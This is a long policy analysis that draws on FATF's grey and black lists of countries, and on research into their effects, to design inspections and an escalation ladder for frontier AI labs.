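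Monaco spent 28 months on the FATF grey list, but almost four years passed between the debate on its report and its removal from the list. The consequences can also outlast the listing. The European Union has its own list of high-risk countries, and Monaco stays on it until the European Commission decides otherwise (Brodie 2026, *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*).

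Vietnam has been on the grey list since June 2023. The deadlines for all ten items in its plan expired in May 2025, according to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that relies on other outlets for these details. As worded, the October 2024 procedures would have allowed FATF to consider moving Vietnam to the black list soon afterwards if most of the items were still unfinished. Vietnam was still on the grey list in October 2026, 17 months after those deadlines. FATF expressed serious concern and will consider its next step if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) described Vietnam as "on notice".

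A week after FATF's June plenary, Vietnam's deputy prime minister signed a new national plan against money laundering, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (2026). In July the government changed its rules on customer checks and on identifying companies' real owners, according to Viet Nam News' *Việt Nam introduces special policies to strengthen anti-money laundering framework* (2026). But it will take longer to find out whether banks and police behave differently.

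Haiti, on the list since June 2021, and Cameroon, on it since June 2023, have also stayed there past their deadlines. All their deadlines had passed by June 2026, and FATF only encouraged them to carry on. FATF's patience is easy to defend in Haiti's case, because armed gangs control much of the capital and black-listing would mostly punish people who have no influence over the plan. But when one country misses its deadlines without consequences, others have less reason to fear theirs.

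These were the lists after the October 2026 plenary, which removed four countries and added none:

| List | Jurisdictions | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Grey (18) | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | To take FATF's findings into account when they assess risk |
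| Black (3) | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence |
| | Iran, North Korea | Countermeasures |

FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from its increased monitoring list and left its black list unchanged, according to the American notice to banks in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Myanmar has been on the black list since October 2022, according to ANI's *FATF Updates High-Risk Jurisdictions List* (2026), and in four years FATF has not moved it up to countermeasures. 品傳媒 reports that Myanmar has until February 2027 to show progress.

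### Whether FATF treats countries equally

None of the 21 jurisdictions on the two lists is itself a member of FATF, although Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Co-operation Council, which is. But FATF has grey-listed members before, including Iceland in 2019, Türkiye in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, and South Africa came off the list in October 2025, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2025). It has never listed a member with an economy as large as Germany's or Japan's.

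This is largely because rich countries get better grades, as FATF's 2022 figures showed. The referral rules also count weak outcomes without considering how much each one affects the rest of the world. In its 2016 evaluation the United States got a "low" for company ownership, because people could set up American companies without telling any authority who owned them. One "low" leads to enhanced follow-up but is far from enough for referral to the review group. Yet a gap in American company law is probably more useful to the world's launderers than six "lows" in a small, poor country. FATF excuses small economies from review but has no rule that makes referral more likely for large ones. A new American report was due for publication in December 2026.

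Russia is the clearest case of politics deciding the outcome. In February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FATF suspended Russia's membership because the war went against its principles. In June 2026, FATF confirmed that the suspension still stood. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to black-list Russia, but FATF has not done so. Suspension keeps Russia out of meetings, but if FATF black-listed Russia, it would ask banks in every country to act against Russian customers. China and India, both FATF members, trade heavily with Russia, and either could block a consensus.

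FATF's restraint is defensible on principle. Russia's last evaluation, in 2019, was fairly favourable, and using the black list to punish a war would make the list look like a general sanctions tool. But the rules allow nominations for serious new risks or a persistent refusal to cooperate, so FATF could consider Russia on those grounds without reference to the war. Outsiders can't tell how much of FATF's silence is due to the evidence and how much to members' votes.

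Pakistan has the opposite complaint. FATF kept it on the grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. By June 2021 Pakistan had completed 26 of the 27 items in its plan, but FATF kept it on the list and agreed a second plan with it for other weaknesses. A month later India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan was still on the list because of India's efforts. Pakistani officials took this as proof that the process was political.

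Jaishankar had a domestic reason to exaggerate, and Pakistan's grades were very poor. The Asia/Pacific Group's 2019 evaluation rated it "low" on ten of the 11 outcomes, and those ratings alone were enough for referral under two of the four rules. So India's hostility doesn't show that Pakistan was wrongly listed. It may have affected how long Pakistan stayed on the list, since deciding whether a plan is complete leaves more room for argument than counting bad grades.

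Rivals and allies seem to have most influenced when FATF acts, and whether it acts against a country whose grades don't trigger a review. A scheme for AI should therefore make escalation automatic up to much more severe measures.

### A ladder for AI labs

FATF's deadlines are too long for frontier AI. At one major model every 110 days or so, a lab would release about ten in the three years that FATF allows a member to make its fixes, and about 13 in the time between Monaco's evaluation and its removal from the list. Here is one possible ladder, using the four grades for results:

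| Step | Trigger | Time to fix the problem | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Every grade is "substantial" or better | Until the next major model | The lab publishes its progress, and inspectors check a sample of it |
| Checked follow-up | Any "moderate" | 60 days, or until staff first use the next major model, if sooner | Inspectors test whether the fix works |
| Formal notice | Any "low", or a missed deadline in checked follow-up | 30 days | Inspectors write to the lab's board and the national supervisor |
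| Public list | No working fix when the notice expires, or the lab withholds evidence | 90 days, under a dated plan | Governments and other customers can stop new purchases |
| Restriction | The plan is overdue | None | The supervisor bars the lab from using or releasing a more capable model until inspectors confirm the fix |

A lab rated "low" would face a restriction after 120 days, and a lab rated "moderate" after at most 180. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Thirty days is enough to turn on a monitoring system that the lab has already built, but perhaps not to hire a testing team. Inspectors could accept a temporary fix, such as limiting who can use the model, while the lab works on a permanent one.

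FATF has no emergency step because a weak company register seldom becomes a crisis overnight. AI needs one because a dangerous model could cause a catastrophe within a day. If a lab is running a model that has crossed a shared danger threshold without working safeguards, the supervisor should be able to restrict that model the same day, without first giving the lab 30 days to fix the problem. The lab should make its argument afterwards.

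Suppose inspectors confirm a "moderate" rating on 15 July for the lab whose biology test missed an ability that outside researchers found within weeks. The lab would otherwise have until 13 September to improve its tests, but it wants its staff to start using a new model on 20 August, which brings the deadline forward. Before that date, an outside team tries the improved tests on the old model. If they still miss the ability, the lab gets a formal notice and has 30 days before it appears on the public list. Withdrawing the old model would not end the matter, because the lab's faulty testing would affect the new model too.

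This ladder depends on the worst grade, not on a count, which avoids the odd result for country B. But if a single "low" can lead to a restriction, inspectors may hesitate to give one. That may be one reason INPO has not used its lowest grade for decades, though perhaps no plant has deserved it. The short private notice is meant to reduce that hesitation, because a lab that fixes the problem within 30 days faces little consequence beyond the published grade.

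### Who decides, and who can stop it

A lab that misses a deadline should move to the next escalation step without a vote. FINRA had the power to mark brokerages as restricted but used it on none in the first year, and penalties that someone must choose to impose often go unused. The independent panel that settles disputed grades could pause a step once, for up to 30 days, and would have to publish its vote and reasons.

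Automatic escalation makes a wrong grade more harmful, so the lab needs a quick way to challenge one. It could appeal to the same panel during the notice period, and the panel would have to decide before the period ended. An appeal shouldn't pause the notice period, or every lab would file one. The lab would come off the list once inspectors, not the panel, had tested the fix. A government that disliked the lab could not keep it on the list by raising new complaints, because those would need a new finding with its own deadline.

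The same approach would help governments that inspect each other's AI supervisors. Suppose ten governments belong to the scheme, and nine vote when the tenth is under review.

| Rule | Friends the reviewed government needs to avoid the next step |
|---|---|
| The step needs consensus, as FATF's public statements do | 1 |
| The step needs a simple majority | 5 |
| The step happens unless seven of the nine vote to stop it | 7 |

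The World Trade Organization used an even stricter version of the last rule for trade disputes. Its members automatically adopted a ruling unless they all agreed to reject it, and since the winning country would never agree, every ruling passed. But the United States refused to approve new judges for the appeals body, and in December 2019 the body lost the ability to hear cases. A dominant member that can't win a vote can still stop a body from working, so an AI scheme should appoint its panel for long, staggered terms, let panelists stay on until they are replaced, and collect several years' funding in advance.

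### When the lab is too important to punish

A dominant lab presents a similar difficulty. Suppose one company makes the best model and runs it for half of the government's departments. Shutting that model down would hurt the government as much as the company, so the company could reasonably doubt that the penalty would ever be imposed.

A restriction on the next model is more believable. The departments keep what they already use, while the lab loses sales and time to its rivals, which it cares about most. The penalty also grows with each month of delay, as the lab falls further behind. It would work less well if the lab's rivals were far behind, or if the government believed it was in a race with another country and wanted the next model as much as the lab did. National security officials would probably ask for an exemption. The law could allow one for a named purpose and a limited time,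 with notice to the legislature, so that one for a military project didn't release the model to everybody.

Smaller penalties that many parties can apply separately also help. An insurer can raise its premium and a hospital can choose another supplier without waiting for the lab's home government. Foreign governments can require a working fix before the lab can sell in their markets. FATF's grey list works partly this way, because each country and bank decides how to respond. But if the penalties are too severe to use, a dominant lab will only be suspended from meetings, as Russia was at FATF, and its business will be unaffected.

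The upper steps also need a law, which the United States doesn't yet have. Labs could set up the lower steps by contract and agree to accept the public list. But competition law would probably stop them from agreeing to hold back a rival's next model, so without a supervisor with legal powers, escalation would end at publicity.

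## Checking whether public listing works and whom it harms

Publicity can be a penalty if other people act on it. When FATF grey-lists a country, most of the damage comes from foreign banks, which may slow its payments or close its accounts. Anyone who wants a similar effect on AI labs needs to know whether listing costs a country money, whether governments change their laws in response, and whether it hinders criminals. The evidence is decent on money and laws but poor on crime.

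### What listing costs a country

National regulators point banks to the FATF lists. According to ABA Banking Journal's *FATF updates list of jurisdictions with anti-money laundering deficiencies* (2025), the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider FATF's stance on listed countries when reviewing their policies. A bank with weak controls can face heavy penalties. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that the bank was penalized more than $3 billion and had its assets capped.

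Banks send money abroad through correspondent accounts, which they hold with one another. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, cite a British estimate that such an account typically costs no more than £2,400 to maintain, and that enhanced checks add between £7,000 and £20,000. Suppose a foreign bank's account brings in £9,000 a year. The British bank makes £6,600 on it without enhanced checks, but loses £3,400 if the checks add £10,000. It then has a reason to close the account even if the foreign bank is honest, whereas an account that brings in £100,000 would still be profitable.

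Collin and colleagues looked for this effect in monthly records from 2004 to mid-2014 from SWIFT, the messaging network banks use to arrange payments. Grey-listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from the rest of the world, while the number they sent didn't consistently change. The study counts payments, not their value, so it can't show how much money was lost. If banks were reacting to strict regulators at home, as the theory holds, payments from strictly regulated countries should have fallen most, but payments from countries with weak controls fell more.

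*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimates that capital inflows fall by 7.6% of GDP when a country is grey-listed. Foreign direct investment, purchases of shares and bonds, and other flows such as bank loans each fall by about 3% of GDP. The estimates use quarterly data for 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To account for other influences on investment, such as American interest rates, economic growth and credit ratings, Kida and Paetzold used lasso, a statistical technique that picks out the control variables that matter most.

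The 7.6% figure is a share of quarterly GDP, so for a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion it represents $1.9 billion, not $7.6 billion. Kida and Paetzold also found that inflows recovered quickly after the first shock, and that money began leaving the country a few quarters before the announcement. Some of the lost money may have moved to informal channels, but apparently most of it did not.

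A newer estimate is much smaller. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, covers 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed at some point. It uses a more elaborate version of the same technique and also compares flows just before and just after FATF published each decision. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter in the $100 billion country. The before-and-after comparison gave a similar drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

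FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may avoid such countries anyway. The before-and-after comparison helps separate the effect of listing from the effect of weak institutions. Institutions don't change overnight, so they are less likely to explain a sudden drop at the publication date. Other bad news in the same quarter could still explain the drop, and the comparison misses money that investors moved earlier because they expected the listing.

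| What the researchers measured | Countries and years | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments received | SWIFT network, 2004–2014 | Down 7–10% |
| Bank money flowing in | 39 countries, 10 of them listed, 2010–2015 | Down 15–16% |
| All capital flowing in | 89 countries, 2000–2017 | Down 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Banking and capital inflows | 86 countries, 45 of them listed, mostly 2005–2022 | Down 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |
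| Bank money flowing in | 126 countries, 29 of them listed, 2000–2015 | No significant change |
| Bank flows to tax havens | 38 havens, 2000–2007 | Little systematic change |

Some of the studies that found no effect are weaker tests of today's list. The tax haven study ended before FATF adopted its current listing process in 2010, and the study of 126 countries used annual data, which can hide a drop lasting two or three quarters. But the large estimates are fragile too. The 15% estimate depends on ten listed countries, and Lagarda and Verastegui acknowledge that results in this field are sensitive to which countries researchers include and how they define listing. For now, the smaller estimates are the most believable. They imply that listing harms a typical country noticeably but not catastrophically, and does more harm to countries that depend more on foreign trade and finance.

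### Whether governments change their laws

In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse argues that banks do most of FATF's enforcement, through a mechanism she calls market enforcement. Banks and investors pull back from a listed country, which hurts its own banks and companies, and those banks and companies press their government to get the country off the list. The country's banks therefore end up lobbying for stricter regulation of themselves, which is unusual.

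Morse's best evidence concerns laws against financing terrorism, which she summarised in a talk published by the UCLA Burkle Center. About 20 countries had strong laws in 2009, and more than 100 did about six years later. FATF began its current listing process in 2010. Five years after listing, almost every listed country had passed a strong law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. The listed countries had started further behind, since none had a strong law in 2009. Germany and Brazil, which FATF never listed, were slower than many countries on the list.

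This comparison is strong evidence that listing changes laws, but weaker evidence that banks are the reason, because a listed government is also under pressure from its action plan and FATF's deadlines. Morse responds that the countries that complied fastest were those for which cross-border banking mattered most. Her examples support the banking explanation less clearly. Bank lending to the Philippines hardly changed when the country first went on the grey list and dropped sharply when FATF threatened something worse. Türkiye gave in partly because FATF threatened its membership.

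Governments may also act out of fear. A finance minister who believes a listing will drive investors away has a reason to act even if the true cost is small. This would explain why governments respond so consistently to a penalty that researchers have trouble measuring.

Inspection can change rules even where no listing follows. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, found that more than 85% of the improvement in countries' ratings came in the roughly three years between an evaluation report and its follow-up. Steady improvement over a ten-year cycle would put only about 30% in that period. FATF tightened its standard between rounds, which may make progress in the rest of the cycle look smaller than it was, but some error of this kind would not close the gap.

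Passing a law is easier than getting results from it. FATF's own ratings show far more countries with good laws than with good results, so public listing can reliably get countries to pass laws and still leave most of the problem in place.

### Whether there is less crime

Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) makes the harshest case against the whole system. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1%. Compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, a hundred times the amount intercepted, and they pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol concedes that the data are poorly validated and the findings can't be definitive.

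The estimate of total criminal money is the least certain of these numbers. The most widely quoted estimate, that criminals launder 2% to 5% of world GDP, comes from the IMF in 1998, according to Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* The UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011) reports a United Nations estimate within that range, $1.6 trillion for 2009. OCCRP's *Criminals May Have Laundered Almost 3% of Global GDP* reports that governments seized or froze about 0.2%.

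European figures are higher. Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* estimated that authorities froze 2.2% of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014 and finally confiscated 1.1%, though only 15 national offices supplied values for confiscations. A later EU report, described in Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*, puts seizures at 2.2% to 4.4%. The range reflects the report's estimates of criminal income, which run from €92 billion to €188 billion, while the value of seizures stays at about €4 billion. In April 2025 the Basel Institute on Governance (2025) still quoted a confiscation rate of about 2%.

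Pol's 0.1% estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but the system would still perform badly by this measure. Even if the true figure were 1%, criminals would keep 99% of the money.

A better reply to Pol is that seizures are a poor measure of success. Suppose a trafficker has $10 million to launder. If police seize 0.1% of criminal money, the trafficker loses $10,000 on average. But if strict banks force the trafficker to use a professional launderer who charges 10% instead of 5%, the trafficker pays an extra $500,000, fifty times as much. Controls could therefore hurt criminals badly while recovering almost nothing. Fracassi and colleagues make a similar point about deterrence.

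Nobody has found this effect. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, reviewed the research and found no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming harder or more expensive. In Maryland Today's *Banks' efforts to curb money laundering fail abysmally, says UMD criminologist*, Reuter called the results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched." Missing data could hide a modest success, but a large one should have shown up after more than thirty years.

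Their review does credit the system with one benefit, which is that American police often use banks' reports of suspicious transactions to support cases against drug traffickers and people smugglers (Global Anticorruption Blog, *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, 2025). That falls far short of making crime unprofitable. The same review found that large fines for breaking the rules don't lower a bank's share price and may even raise it, perhaps because investors are relieved that the case is over.

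Fracassi and colleagues came closest to a proper test of FATF's inspections. FATF fixes the order of evaluations years ahead, so the researchers could compare countries that had just been inspected with countries still waiting. Recorded cases of money laundering rose by 31% after an inspection, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud did not measurably change over the next four years. Trade fell by 3.7%, while foreign direct investment rose by 8.1%, perhaps because investors like well-run banking systems. The rise in investment doesn't contradict the finding that grey-listing drives money away, because most inspected countries are never grey-listed.

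The 31% rise could mean that police catch more launderers, or that governments open more cases because inspectors count them. The lack of change in other crimes is also ambiguous, because better policing raises the number of recorded crimes while deterrence lowers it, and the two effects can cancel out. Fracassi and colleagues warn that crime data are noisy and that four years may be too short.

Terrorism should be easier to study because attacks are visible. Morse told the UCLA Burkle Center audience that attacks and deaths fall after a country adopts a comprehensive law against terrorist financing, but she wouldn't call the law the cause. Jessica Davis, a Canadian specialist in terrorist financing, reports in Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* that terrorism was still increasing three years after FATF listed a country. The result held in seven of her eight statistical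 models, but it is preliminary, and FATF may list countries partly because terrorism there is getting worse. Davis doesn't think the result is a reason to abandon the process.

Some of the disagreement is about what the system is for. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, distinguishes fighting laundering as an evil in itself from fighting it to reduce the crimes behind it. A country that convicts more launderers has made progress on the first goal and possibly none on the second. AI inspections could create a similar confusion if labs improve their test records each year while dangerous models reach the public as often as before.

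An AI scheme could avoid FATF's mistake by collecting figures before it starts, such as how often outsiders find model abilities that the developer missed. It could also draw lots for the order of the first inspections, which would give researchers a fairer comparison than they have had for most FATF penalties. But with so few frontier labs, even a well-run experiment would detect only large effects.

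### Whom the list hurts

Banks drop customers who cost too much to check, often in small, poor countries, rather than punishing the officials who neglected those countries' laws. Morse told the UCLA Burkle Center audience that local banks in the Caribbean once had four or five international banks to work with and now often have one, which can charge more. For a while no international bank would serve Nauru or Vanuatu. The grey list isn't the only cause, because stricter capital rules after the 2008 financial crisis also made these accounts less profitable.

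South Sudan has trouble raising money abroad and has received less development aid because it can't meet FATF's standards, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog. A government that lacks trained prosecutors then has less money to train them. Migrants may also pay more to send wages home, or turn to informal dealers whom the police can't easily monitor, which would move ordinary money into the channels FATF worries about most.

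Some of this harm outlasts the listing. Lagarda and Verastegui found that countries recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows after leaving the list. They suggest that the cause is the fixed cost of rebuilding a banking relationship. A bank that closes an account to save £10,000 a year has little reason to spend money reopening it when FATF delists the country.

The list also affects regions unevenly. Insight Threat Intelligence counted 12 African countries on it in June 2025 and only three jurisdictions from the rich North (Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands). By October 2026 only four of the 18 listed jurisdictions were African, so the balance can change fairly fast. Yet Nazzari and Reuter point out that nearly every large American and Western European bank has paid a fine for breaking anti-money-laundering rules, and that the United States has left lawyers and estate agents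 largely outside its controls.

Governments can also use the standard against their critics. In Recommendation 8, FATF asks countries to stop terrorists from abusing charities. It introduced the rule in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, and for years described charities as particularly vulnerable to such abuse. A government that wanted to close a critical human rights group could present the closure as compliance with an international standard.

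Türkiye is one documented case. After FATF criticised its controls in 2019, parliament passed a law in December 2020 that was officially about the financing of weapons of mass destruction. The law also let the interior ministry suspend charity officials who faced terrorism charges, which Turkish prosecutors often bring against journalists and activists. India's government tightened its laws on foreign funding and terrorist financing partly to meet FATF's standards, and the authorities have used those laws against many civil society groups. Amnesty International stopped working in India in 2020 after the authorities froze its bank accounts. It later accused both governments of exploiting FATF's process.

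Both governments had other reasons to restrict their critics and might have done so anyway. FATF gave them a respectable excuse, and for years it focused more on countries that regulated charities too little than on those that regulated them too much.

FATF has changed this slowly. In 2016 it dropped the claim that charities are particularly vulnerable. In 2021 it reviewed the unintended consequences of its standards, and in 2023 it rewrote Recommendation 8 so that measures must be focused, proportionate and based on risk, and must not unduly disrupt legitimate charities. Assessors in the current round can criticise a government for overreach. When FATF grey-listed Türkiye in 2021, it also asked the government not to let supervision discourage lawful fundraising. In February 2025 FATF changed its rules on risk to encourage simpler checks for low-risk customers, which should help poor people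 open accounts.

These are sensible reforms, but FATF took 15 years to drop a damaging phrase and 22 to rewrite the rule. An instruction to be proportionate is also unlikely to change banks' behaviour much, because a bank can lose a lot of money for serving a bad customer and almost nothing for turning away a good one.

### Who would play the banks' part for AI

If an inspectorate put a frontier lab on a public list, no group of companies would have the same reasons to react that banks do. Banks are penalized for serving the wrong customers, have to spend more on checking risky ones, and have plenty of other customers. Some companies in the AI business would need similar incentives for listing to have a similar effect.

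Chip and cloud suppliers seem best placed to act against a listed lab, because a lab can't train a frontier model without them, but they are also the labs' partners. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI. A supplier that cut off a listed lab would lose one of its biggest customers and possibly some of the value of its stake in the lab. Google would have a different conflict of interest, because it builds its own frontier models and would be deciding whether to cut off a rival. A lab that owns its data centres could do without the cloud companies, though it might still need to buy more chips.

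Suppliers would therefore need a legal duty. But a duty to check customers, modelled on banking, would fall hardest on small customers, which are probably the least dangerous. Suppose a cloud company had to spend $2 million a year on monitoring each listed customer, and made a 20% profit on its sales. A frontier lab that spends $5 billion a year would bring in $1 billion in profit, so the supplier would pay for the checks. A startup that spends $3 million would bring in only $600,000, so the supplier would drop it. A regulator could avoid this by directly ordering limits on a named lab's computing power, but the penalty would then no longer be one that the market imposes by itself.

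Governments are large buyers and can act without a new law, but their record so far isn't encouraging. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Six days later the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The agency that arranges federal software deals reportedly dropped Grok from an offer that summer, but by September it was selling Grok for 42 cents per agency.

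Governments can also use purchasing to punish a lab for being careful. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court. A purchasing rule would need to be tied to inspectors' findings and leave ministers little room to add or remove names. Otherwise, a lab's listing would depend mostly on how well it gets on with the government.

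Blocking market access has worked faster. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women without their consent, and xAI restricted the feature within days. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI made changes and restored access within about a month. Neither case isolates the effect of blocking, since other regulators were also pressing the same companies. Both problems were also easy to see and fairly cheap to fix. Delaying a frontier model by six months would be a much larger demand, and a lab might leave a small market rather than comply.

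The import bans that Trager and colleagues proposed would extend this pressure to goods that contain AI but would do little about downloaded models.

Penalties under existing laws range from very small to large. California's Senate Bill 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a lab that takes in $10 billion a year. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the same lab could owe $300 million. Banks' experience suggests that even a fine of this size may not change much by itself. Labs probably fear the Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market more.

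Insurers gave INPO's nuclear inspections some of their force, but in AI they have mostly tried to limit their exposure. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from standard business policies. That might eventually create a market for separate AI cover, with prices based on inspections. At present, though, an insurer that excludes the risk has no reason to find out which labs are safer, and the biggest labs can pay many claims from their own funds.

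A lab's customers are the closest match to banks. A hospital or law firm can often switch to another lab's model without rebuilding everything, much as a bank can do without one foreign account. But unlike banks, customers face no added burden if they stay with a listed lab. Their own regulators could create one by requiring extra checks on that lab's models.

Suppose a hospital pays $500,000 a year for a lab's model. When the lab goes on the list, the hospital regulator requires independent tests that cost $300,000 a year, while moving to another lab would cost $200,000 once. The hospital has a good reason to leave without being ordered to. The prospect of losing customers before any fine arrived would give the lab a reason to fix the problem before the list came out. The costs would fall partly on the hospital, which did nothing wrong, so regulators should pay for shared tests where many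 customers use the same model. Listing would work less well if every frontier lab were on the list, because customers would have no unlisted lab to move to.

Nobody has published an estimate for AI labs comparable to those in the studies of grey-listed countries. The episodes above suggest that a bad safety finding does a lab little harm unless a government blocks the product, and even then the harm may last only weeks.

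### How a safety list could hurt the wrong developers

A list that relied on customers and suppliers would also put small labs at a disadvantage, as banks do with small accounts, because compliance has a large fixed cost. A test programme that costs $5 million is 0.05% of revenue for a lab that earns $10 billion and 25% for one that earns $20 million. If both were listed for the same weakness, the large lab could hire staff and get off the list in two months, while the small one might lose its customers before it could fix the problem. Public funding for tests, or a shared testing centre, would reduce the gap more safely than a lower standard for small labs, since their models can be dangerous too.

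Foreign developers face a different risk, which is that evaluations may be used to promote their domestic competitors. In 2025 several governments banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot from official devices, mostly because of worries about data. That September the US government's AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation in which DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than the American models tested. The findings may well be right, since DeepSeek's models had weak safeguards in other tests. But the commerce secretary presented them as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous, which made the evaluation look like promotion for American companies. A list would be more believable if inspectors ran the same tests on domestic and foreign models and published the results together.

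Open-weight developers would have the most trouble getting off a list, because they can publish a safer version but can't change the copies people already have. If the list judged the old model, the developer could stay listed forever. Websites that host the model might also remove it as a precaution, along with harmless versions that researchers depend on. The list should therefore name a specific model and problem, say whether a newer version fixes the problem, and avoid labelling everything the developer makes.

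Governments could abuse an AI standard as they abused Recommendation 8. For example, a government could use a rule requiring developers to prevent "harmful persuasion" to stop chatbots from discussing corruption. FATF added its protections for charities after the damage had begun. An AI standard could list from the start what governments may not do in its name, and inspectors could mark down governments that break this rule, as they would those that fail to supervise their labs.

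When a lab leaves the list, inspectors could also notify every regulator that had ordered extra checks, and those checks should end the same day unless the regulator gives a separate reason to keep them. Some customers would still stay away, as some banks do after a country leaves the grey list. Grey-listed countries have recovered only partly, which suggests taking that loss into account when deciding how serious a problem must be before a lab is listed.

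## A worked design for five developers and for a group of governments

Suppose five labs agree to regular inspections and, separately, three governments agree to review how well each supervises its own labs. The two designs below start from FATF's staffing and calendar and change whatever doesn't fit. The numbers are illustrative unless a source is named.

### Five labs on FATF's staffing and calendar

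With five assessors and three reviewers for each inspection, a round of five labs takes 40 assignments. If the labs share the work equally, each supplies eight people. FATF also takes its reviewers from countries that didn't supply the assessors, and five labs can just about manage the same:

| Lab inspected | Inspectors come from | Reviewers come from |
|---|---|---|
| A | B (3), C (2) | D (2), E (1) |
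| B | C (3), D (2) | E (2), A (1) |
| C | D (3), E (2) | A (2), B (1) |
| D | E (3), A (2) | B (2), C (1) |
| E | A (3), B (2) | C (2), D (1) |

No two labs in this rota inspect each other. A inspects D and E, and B and C inspect A. If A's inspectors write a harsh report on D, D can respond only through the reviewers it sends to A, and FATF's reviewers can't change a report. As long as the rota never reverses, it prevents direct swaps, in which a lab had the most to lose by reporting a problem. It doesn't help if several labs agree to punish anyone who reports a problem.

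The workload is modest. If each inspector spends 60 working days on an assignment and each reviewer spends 10, one inspection takes 330 days of work and the whole round takes 1,650, about a year of full-time work for seven or eight people.

The rota puts rivals' engineers inside each lab, where trade secrets and competition law would stop them from seeing most of the useful evidence. So the design keeps the 40 assignments but fills them from a joint inspectorate, which the labs pay for through a common fund. The reviewers for lab A come from the inspectorate's teams at the other labs. Rival labs contribute tests instead of people.

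FATF's calendar suits AI labs much less well than its staffing does. A country and FATF's staff agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary. The visit lasts 13 to 16 working days, the report comes out about 35 weeks later, and the next evaluation follows after about six years. If a lab makes a safety-relevant change every three months, such as a new model or a new way for staff to use one, 24 changes will pass between visits, compared with four if visits are yearly.

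FATF needs a long cycle mainly because it has so many members. It normally debates two or three reports at each of its three plenaries a year, so getting through its 38 member countries takes between four and just over six years. Reports on five labs would fill about two plenaries, so the workload would allow a yearly round.

### How fast labs changed in 2026

One change every three months is a conservative guess. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September. OpenAI also released five models in those months, counting GPT-5.6, which reached the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #77*, 2026). Both companies averaged about 53 days between releases, roughly half the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues cited in 2025. Segreto found a similar pace in *The Release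 Clock*, a personal blog post that counts 23 flagship releases from seven labs in the first half of 2026, or one every 55 days per lab.

A lab that released a model every 55 days would release about 40 between six-yearly visits, and six or seven between yearly ones. It would release about ten between FATF's deadline for everyone to agree on dates and the plenary meeting. Releases also bunch together. Four frontier labs released major models within 25 days in late 2025, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), so a single travelling team would have had to audit four labs at once.

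A coding agent consists of a model and the software that lets it run commands and edit files, and the software changes as well as the model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex agent averaged 12.4 software releases a week between March 2025 and February 2026, and Google's Gemini agent averaged 10.3. Most of these were probably trivial fixes, but if one Codex release in 100 affected safety, that would still be about six a year.

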